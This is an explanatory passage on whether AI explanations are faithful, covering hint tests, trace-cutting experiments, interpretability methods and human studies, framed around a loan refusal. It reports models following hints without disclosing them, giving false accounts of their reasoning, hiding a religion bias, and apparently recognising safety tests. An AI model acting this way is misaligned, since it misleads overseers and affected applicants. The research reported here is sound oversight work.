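In 2025, Anthropic wrote in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that the hint test no longer worked because newer Claude models had largely stopped following hints. Redwood Research checked this claim on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and found that all still followed hints. Newer Claude models did so less than older ones, though Fable 5 followed wrong hints more than any other Claude model in the test.

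All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from models switching to the correct answer by chance. When Redwood Research dropped every question that the model sometimes got right without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points. One plausible reason for the remaining gap is that a model given a correct hint can often find a good argument for the answer and write that down, while a model given a wrong hint has little to cite except the hint. Tests with wrong hints are less affected by chance switches, but if this explanation is right, they may overstate how often models disclose influences that lead them to a correct answer.

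Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 disclosed hints fairly often, but the later GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, even though they followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates in the study. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the traces of its newer GPT-6 Astra are less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models.

The companies behind most of these newer models show users only a summary of the trace, which may leave out a hint that the full trace mentions. This makes comparisons with older models unreliable. But a lender using such a model through the company's service sees the same kind of summary, so a low rate still describes the explanations the lender would get.

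The correct-hint results rest on few questions, in some cases only 14 per model on MMLU. An automated research system carried out most of the project under human direction, and the write-up gives about an 85% chance that all its basic conclusions are accurate.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Unlike the hint test, which changes the question, the test by Lanham and colleagues changes only the trace, to find out whether the answer depends on it. They used a language model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 traces for each question.

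The first test was to cut each reasoning trace short, after no sentences, one sentence, two sentences and so on, and have the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer wherever the trace is cut, the trace made no difference to the answer.

In another test, a second model introduced a mistake into one sentence of the written reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of people owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The correct reasoning multiplied the two and got 7.2%. The altered reasoning used 20% instead of 24%, so the model got 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Its answer to that problem clearly depended on the written calculation.

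The table gives results for four of the eight sets. The middle columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where the trace was cut or a mistake was inserted.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without and with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% and 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% and 43% |
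| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% and 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% and 96% |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer with or without its reasoning. On the logic problems, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a trace could help the model in ways readers can't see. The model might encode information in its choice of words, so they had another model reword the traces, and accuracy stayed about the same. The model might also benefit just from having more text to compute over, so they replaced the traces with rows of dots, and accuracy did not improve. These results make both forms of hidden reasoning unlikely for that model, but its traces averaged only four sentences. The models Young tested had median trace lengths of 827 to 3,818 tokens, which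 leaves more room for both.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, writing out the reasoning changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion. A more capable model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning, so the written reasoning is more likely to be unnecessary.

The loan officer can run these tests herself if she can edit the trace and have the model continue from it, which many commercial services don't allow. She could change "missed three payments" to "missed no payments" and see whether the model still refuses. If it approves, the refusal depended on that sentence. If it still refuses, she has learned less, because the model may have ignored the trace and relied on the application, or the trace may contain another reason that was enough by itself.

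### Influences that nobody planted

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat leaked grading code differently from anything in a real loan application. In 2025 Arcuschin and other researchers looked for unfaithful traces in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. Some models did this repeatedly on the same pairs, with a reasonable-looking argument each time, which suggests that something other than the argument produced the "yes". This happened in only a small share of cases.

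In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes facts that might matter, such as religion or writing style. For each fact, the software writes two versions of every application, one with the fact and one without, and gives both to the model being tested. The software reports the fact if it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

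In one of the loan results, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as too large to overlook when it refused one version, and as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other.

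Across seven models, the search also found that sex and race affected hiring decisions, usually by 3 to 5 percentage points and in favour of women and Black applicants. Other effects came from factors few people would have thought to test, such as fluency in Spanish. The search excluded many other facts because the models did cite them.

The 12.4% probably understates how often Claude disclosed a real influence. Claude answered each version only once, so some decisions would have changed regardless of religion, and we wouldn't expect the reasoning in those cases to cite it. The difference in approvals across 2,500 pairs is far too large to be chance, which is strong evidence that religion affected them, but it doesn't show which applicants lost a loan because of their religion.

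### Silence and false statements

A trace that doesn't mention a hint is incomplete, but every sentence in it may be true. A trace can also misstate how the model got its answer, for example by describing schoolbook carrying for a sum the model worked out internally in another way. Researchers often call both kinds of trace unfaithful, but the two kinds mislead and are detected in different ways.

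A tester can tell that a trace left out an influence only by learning of that influence from another source, usually an experiment. A false statement can sometimes be caught without knowing the real influence. If a trace reads "These debts rule out approval", the lender can look for approved applicants with the same debts. In the religion example, the trace left out religion, and its claim that the debts were too large was false as an explanation of the difference between the two applications.

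A model that doesn't mention an influence may still have used its written reasoning to reach the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could work. It could lead the model to accept an argument it would otherwise have seen as flawed, or it could slightly influence many steps without being mentioned in any of them. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* adds that a model may leave out a hint because mentioning it doesn't help the model reach an answer.

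This distinction is behind a dispute over whether a trace is an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. It warns against this because traces can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that much of the evidence comes from hint tests, which count a trace as unfaithful merely for not mentioning the hint. That standard assumes a model's internal computation could be written out as a neat series of steps.

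The reply is right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a trace false, but that doesn't help the refused applicant much. The GDPR entitles her to know what the lender actually applied to her data, and a trace that omits her religion doesn't give her that information, even if everything else in it is true.

A model's failure to mention a hint matters less when the hint didn't affect its answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the hint in those cases too. It calls this hidden unfaithfulness, which seems too harsh for an explanation that may have left out nothing that affected the answer. But someone checking whether applicants had slipped instructions into their forms would want the model to mention them, whether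 or not they worked.

### When the task needs the reasoning

Most hints in these tests are easy to use. A model can read "the answer is (A)" and choose (A) without writing anything about it. METR tested whether traces become more informative when the hint is too hard to use without written reasoning.

METR collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so that a model could not succeed by guessing, and used only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then supplied 131 clues to the answers, ranging from ones that stated the number to ones that required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR had each model decode them without writing anything first.

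When the model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its traces nearly always showed that it had used the clue. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps of decoding the clue nor mentioned using one. In those three, the model might have solved the problem without the clue.

This count includes traces that show the steps but misstate where they came from. METR gives the example of a model that does the clue's arithmetic correctly but writes that it saw the numbers in a dream. Under a stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues. A reader could usually follow the calculation but couldn't rely on the trace to explain why the model did it.

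The traces were good enough to detect that a model had used a clue. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the trace but not the clue. o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on the easiest clues, probably because a trace that jumps to the right answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious. A loan refusal wouldn't look suspicious in this way, because refusing an applicant takes no unusual skill.

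METR's setup was unnatural because the models often ignored the clues until METR firmly told them to use them, and that instruction may also have made them mention the clues more. METR also tested only three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B), all now old. *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable* (2026) supports the main finding with a different method and 11 models from six families. Those models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but when a hint required computation, they gave the answer it pointed to hardly more often than they would have by chance.

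These results fit those of Lanham and colleagues, whose model depended on its trace for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. They also suggest which parts of a loan decision a trace can explain. If the model has to add up an applicant's debts and compare them with her income over several years, it probably needs to write the calculation down, and the officer can check each step. But the model can take her religion into account without calculating anything. METR gives a similar example, a model that considers protected characteristics when it reads a CV, as a case where the trace may reveal nothing. A lender that wants to show that religion played no part should therefore change the religion in a large number of applications and compare the decisions, regardless of what the traces contain.

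## Checking an explanation against the model's internal computation

A lender can compare thousands of applications to learn whether religion affects its language model's decisions, but the comparison won't show how the model gets from an applicant's stated religion to a refusal. To find that out, someone has to record the numbers the model computes in between, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

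### Layers, activations and features

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the lists to compute new numbers, which it adds back in. The model uses the last layer's numbers to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, then converts the logits into probabilities. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They are different for every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

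Most layers have two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so "Refuse" at the end can depend on "missed payments" near the start. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes information at each position using units called neurons.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually study features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a pattern across many numbers that stands for a concept. For example, if activations had only two numbers and "Texas" were the direction (3, 4), the activation (6, 8) would contain a lot of "Texas" because it points the same way, while (4, −3) would contain none because it is at right angles. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is their interpretation and can be wrong.

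### Information the model holds but does not use

A tester may be able to work out an applicant's religion from the model's activations even if religion didn't affect the decision. If one application contains the word "Catholic" and another "Lutheran", the activations at that word have to differ in the first layer, because that is how the model represents which word it has read. A tester could train a small classifier to tell them apart almost perfectly, even if every later layer ignored the difference. Similarly, the lender keeps the applicant's phone number on file but doesn't use it to calculate her score.

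A classifier's failure to find the information also proves little, because the classifier may test for the wrong pattern. The tester has to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a technique that overwrites some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, gives an example with three runs:

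1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position in the text, replace the activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the output of the third run moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. The tester repeats the third run for other layers and positions to find where the model holds that difference.

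A common way to measure the movement is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Write *L* for this difference:

$$\text{share of the effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{Colosseum}}}{L_{\text{Eiffel}} - L_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

If *L* is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after patching, the copied activation carries 6/8, or 75%, of the effect.

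The toy lender example shows why testers need a graded measure. Suppose the lender's points model calculates one subtotal for the job and customer status and another for the missed payments and the move, then adds them. The tester patches the refused applicant's run with values from an otherwise identical applicant with no missed payments.

| Run | Job and customer status | Payments and move | Score |
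|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Refused applicant | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Refused applicant, first subtotal copied in | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Refused applicant, second subtotal copied in | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The second subtotal accounts for the entire 3-point difference. But all four runs end in refusal, so a tester who recorded only the decisions would conclude that neither subtotal mattered.

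Patching also can't show how the model processes what the two inputs have in common. Both prompts ask where a landmark is, so the experiment doesn't show what makes the model answer with a city. The second input has the same role as the foil in a contrastive question.

### Ablation

Patching replaces an activation with a specific alternative, while ablation tries to delete the information in it. As with deleted inputs, the tester still has to choose what to put in its place. The simplest choice is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the activation having its usual average value. They used that average instead. This method, called mean ablation, removes whatever varies between inputs, such as which name a sentence contains, and keeps whatever stays the same, such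 as the presence of a name at that point. Testers can also add random noise or use an activation from another input, which amounts to patching.

### A circuit in GPT-2

A circuit is a set of model components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Wang and colleagues looked for one in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The task was to complete a sentence about two people with the correct name. In one example, the sentence mentions Mary and John and stops after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases.

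They proposed that the model uses 26 heads to find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. To test the proposal, they ablated the heads outside this group of 26 and measured the average logit difference between the two names, which was 3.56 for the full model. They used three criteria.

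| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit performs as well as the whole model | It kept 87% of the logit difference |
| Completeness | The circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same parts | The gap was small for random sets of parts, but a search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | Every part of the circuit matters, at least once certain others are gone | Each part changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value |

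"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It requires only that the circuit reproduce the model's performance, which is closer to what NIST calls fidelity.

That is why the second criterion is necessary. Suppose a model has two parallel mechanisms and either is enough to produce the answer, as either sufficient reason is enough to refuse the applicant. A circuit containing only one of them would reproduce the output perfectly but leave out half of what the model does. To detect this, the tester removes a set of parts *K* from both the circuit *C* and the whole model *M*. With *F* as the average logit difference, the test is whether

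$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small for every choice of *K*. A gap of 3.09 is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of this test. A simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison was about as faithful as the full one, but failed even the easier versions.

When the researchers ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads replaced their function. An ablation that has little effect therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't using the ablated part.

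The proposed mechanism also predicted a weakness. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, repeating the other name should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the duplicate-name explanation, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

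### Attribution graphs

The GPT-2 circuit explains one narrow task in a small model. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method for tracing individual answers in much larger models. The first step is to train a replacement model, which imitates the original's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each position in a text.

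The replacement is imperfect. The best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that excluded the tokens the original predicted most confidently. When tracing a particular answer, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected replacement then matches the original's output exactly, but the error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

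The attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another and the output. If *a* is the activation of feature *s* and *w* is the strength of its connection to a later feature *t*, the total input to *t* is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Error nodes and prompt tokens contribute to this sum in the same way. So each feature has something like the toy lender's points table, showing how much everything before it added or subtracted. The researchers remove the parts that contribute little and manually group features with similar roles.

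The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or activate features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another that was more direct. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph predicted this particular answer, which makes it much stronger evidence than an arbitrary wrong answer, since almost any damage can make a model fail.

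In a medical case from the same paper, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and Claude suggested asking whether she had visual disturbances. The graph traced this suggestion to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. Suppressing those features changed Claude's most likely suggestion to asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the graph showed as the alternative diagnosis. Claude's own explanation also named preeclampsia, so the internal evidence supported it in this case.

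Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where their method worked. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In another of their cases, the model's explanation of its own answer was wrong. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

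The attribution graph instead shows two paths. One estimates the size of the sum. In it, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95, and neither carries a 1. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer within the longer conversation.

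Ameisen and colleagues tested these paths by intervening on them. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. Despite this mismatch, the results support two largely separate paths.

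Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and most people who explain a sum describe carrying. It learned to do sums through adjustments to its parameters, and those adjustments did not have to produce the same method.

A simulatability test would probably not have caught this false explanation. Someone who believed that Claude carried the 1 would correctly predict 95, along with Claude's answer to every other sum it gets right. The explanation would fail only on sums that Claude gets wrong, because errors in a size estimate look different from those caused by a forgotten carry. A pupil could still use the explanation to check that 95 is correct, but an engineer trying to fix Claude's arithmetic would look for a carrying step that isn't there.

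The case concerns a self-explanation, not a reasoning trace. Had Claude written out the carrying first, its answer might have depended on those steps.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

A circuit's score, such as 87%, depends partly on how the researchers ran the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices a tester has to make about the ablation, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what value to put in, and whether to damage a working run or repair a corrupted one. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same choices. Seemingly insignificant changes to the method had large effects on the scores.

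"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" argues that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. Wang and colleagues replaced activations outside their circuit with averages from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. Those averages still contained the grammar of the sentence, so the circuit only had to choose the right name. If the researchers had set those activations to zero instead, the circuit would also have had to work out that a name should come next. A circuit's score should therefore be reported with the ablation used, just as an attribution should be reported with its baseline.

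### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with the method fixed, several circuits can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and then that they aren't both true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could try every possible circuit.

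Researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a sequence of logical steps in 535.8 different ways on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for matches inside the network. With only two candidates, they found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

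The problem grew with network size, and the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but none of the networks trained at different sizes had exactly one.

The applicant's two sufficient reasons can both be true of the lender's model, but most of these explanations are incompatible with each other because they make conflicting claims about which neurons do what. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but they want to see that demonstrated. They also discuss the reply that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model's behaviour, in which case having several incompatible ones is harmless.

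That reply works for an engineer but is risky for an auditor, because a developer with thousands of equally good circuits to choose from could present the one that looks most innocent. Narrower claims are safer. For example, swapping Texas for California changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento, whatever the full circuit is, and an auditor can repeat that experiment.

### What the graphs leave out

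Attribution graphs are also incomplete. In the largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error, which measures how far the features' output is from that of the original MLPs, was 21.7%. Error nodes add back this difference without explaining it. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. Interventions also affect the replacement model differently from the original. The effects are reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences build up over further layers.

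A graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information the model moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but it didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as correct. For a loan refusal, a graph might similarly show that the model used the paragraph about debts, but not why it attended to that paragraph rather than the one about income.

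Reading a graph takes time and judgement, because even a pruned one often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled addition features from text examples alone, and they could correct those mistakes only because arithmetic let them check every case. The same check isn't possible for a concept like "unreliable borrower", because nobody can list every possible case.

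### Access to the weights

Patching, ablation and attribution graphs all require access to the model's weights, so a lender that uses a model through a company's online service usually can't run them. If it runs them on a different, open model instead, it can't assume that the results apply to the model it uses.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weights models. The *circuit-tracer* package also lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes, but it works only with models for which someone has already trained replacement features. A lender that expects to have to defend its decisions could consider whether these tools support a model before choosing it.

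### Comparing methods, and training models to report

Researchers have also begun to compare these methods on common tests. The results of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, support the use of attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributes to the model's output. They also cast doubt on how well sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into features, recover variables that the researchers already knew the model was using.

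Another approach is to train a model to report on its own computation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability methods to establish what was happening inside a model, then trained language models to describe what its features encode, how its activations affect one another, and how much particular input words influence its output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even a much more capable one.

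This is better evidence of privileged self-knowledge than the small advantage self-explanations had in the simulatability test, because the questions are about the model's internals. But the training can only be as good as the methods that supplied the answers, which have the limits described above. A lender with such a model should still check a sample of its reports by intervening.

### Words the model is ready to write

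In July 2026 Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic described a way to read some of a model's intermediate states as words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ it computes

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

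Here *h* is the list of numbers at a given layer and position. The fraction measures how much a small change at position *t* in layer ℓ would change the last layer's numbers at the same or a later position *t′*. Averaging over a thousand prompts is meant to pick out what an activation generally leads the model to write, rather than its effect in one context. The tool then produces a ranked list of words for each activation.

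The lists can include concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests, they included words like "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the representations of these concepts, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. This intervention is useful because the words alone would show only that the information was present, not that it affected the model's behaviour.

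When researchers suppress the representations the lens detects, a model can still write fluently and draw many inferences, though it does poorly at more complex reasoning. Much of its processing must happen outside those representations, so the auditor can't conclude that religion played no part in a loan decision just because "religion" never appears in the lists. The basic version of the lens also covers only concepts that the model can write as a single token, and its results are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers.

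The paper compares these representations to a theory of consciousness in the human brain. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with Anthropic before it was published, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. An auditor doesn't need to settle whether Claude is conscious, because the lens is useful only if interventions confirm what it shows.

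### What an auditor gains, and what the applicant needs

Suppose a lender's model gives debt as the reason for rejections in its reasoning traces, but its approval rate changes with the applicant's religion. An auditor with access to the weights can take pairs of applications that differ only in religion and patch activations from one into the other to find where religion affects the decision. If suppressing the features there closes the gap in approvals across a thousand applications, she has good evidence of how religion affects the model. She can then check whether other details, such as the name of a religious school, activate the same features. After the lender retrains the model, she can check whether it still uses religion without mentioning it.

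If she only wants to know whether religion affects decisions, changing it in the applications is still the better test. It takes less work, doesn't require access to the weights, and measures the combined effect of every path through the model, including any that an attribution graph would miss.

The refused applicant can't act on any of this directly, because she can't change a feature inside the model, and a graph with hundreds of nodes wouldn't tell her what would get her approved. Such a graph is also no more concise or intelligible than the complex formula that the Court of Justice said was not enough.

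A patient may still benefit from an internal test that someone else runs. In the medical case, the whole graph supports one sentence she could understand: the model suggested asking about her vision because her symptoms pointed to preeclampsia. The experiment gives her doctor a reason to believe that sentence without her having to see the graph.

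## Testing whether people can use the explanation

A faithful explanation can still fail to help its reader. The toy lender could send the refused applicant its logistic formula and her score. Both would be correct, but few people could use them to work out what to change. Even models that researchers usually consider readable become harder to use as they grow. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what such models would output, and participants became less accurate as the number of operations increased.

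To find out whether readers understand an explanation, someone has to give it to people and measure what they can do with it, because running the model can't show this.

### Why ratings are not enough

The easiest test is to ask readers what they think of an explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a 2026 paper on detecting fake reviews, asked people to compare highlighted words with explanations written by a language model. They preferred the written explanations on all six measures, including trust, understandability and help with decisions. For satisfaction, the average preference was 1.27 standard deviations from "about the same", a large effect. But these preferences don't show that written explanations help anyone catch more fake reviews.

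*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and to predict how a model would respond to altered inputs. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for records of people's income. Both ranges include zero, so the ratings may not have indicated which explanations helped.

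A faithful explanation can even get poor ratings. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. If a model relies on odd features, a faithful explanation will look odd, and readers may prefer a false one that looks sensible.

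### What to measure instead

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. An application-grounded test gives people a real task, such as loan officers reviewing applications. A human-grounded test gives people a simplified task, which makes it cheaper and lets laypeople take part. A functionally grounded test involves no people and measures a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as the number of reasons in a letter. It is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy is good. Simulatability tests that use language models as predictors also involve no people, so they need the same kind of evidence that the models are a good proxy for people.

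The table shows how the toy lender could test three uses of an explanation.

| Task | What participants do | Control groups | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model | Guess its output for new applicants | The same example decisions with no reasons, or with reasons taken from random applicants | Share of guesses that match the model's output, whether or not that output is right |
| Notice a wrong output | Decide applications with the model's advice, some of it wrong | The advice alone, or the advice with an empty reason | Share of wrong advice accepted and share of right advice rejected |
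| Contest or act | Find a mistake in a refused application, or choose what to change | A bare refusal, or a refusal with an empty reason | Share who find the mistake, or whose changes would get the applicant approved |

### Explanations without content

The test includes an empty reason because people may respond to being given any reason, even one that tells them nothing. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which they already knew.

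In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second saw empty ones, for example that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The third saw real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the system's certainty.

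People reported similar trust after empty and real explanations, and generally less when they got no explanation. Four people in each group that got explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did. With ten people in a group, chance could produce a gap of that size almost one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that empty explanations change behaviour. The result is still a good reason to include empty explanations as a control. If the lender compared its letter only with a refusal that gave no explanation, it couldn't tell whether the content of the letter had helped.

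*Quality Without Usefulness*, a 2026 study of explanations written by language models, used empty explanations as a control. Judges were 45.0% accurate without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with an empty one, and the differences were not statistically significant. The judges in this experiment were also language models, so the result doesn't show how people would respond.

### Predicting what the model will do

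Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted its output for an altered version of that input.

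The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, students could have scored well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model. In the first version, the researchers also kept the explained examples separate from the new inputs, because an explanation of a case can reveal the model's output for that case.

The study tested five types of explanation. LIME raised people's accuracy on the income records by 11.25 percentage points, from an average starting point of about 71%. A method that showed the most similar example the model had learned raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.53 points, from about 63%. No other effect was statistically clear. These two results come from a total of 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect about one to pass by chance. The estimates were also imprecise, and LIME's improvement could plausibly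 be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. The results give no good reason to assume that an explanation helps, though they don't show that the other methods are useless.

In one example, a model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The Anchors method finds conditions that make the model's output very likely to stay the same, much like the relaxed sufficient reasons described earlier. Here it returned the single word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation applied only when "bittersweet" was present, so it couldn't help them.

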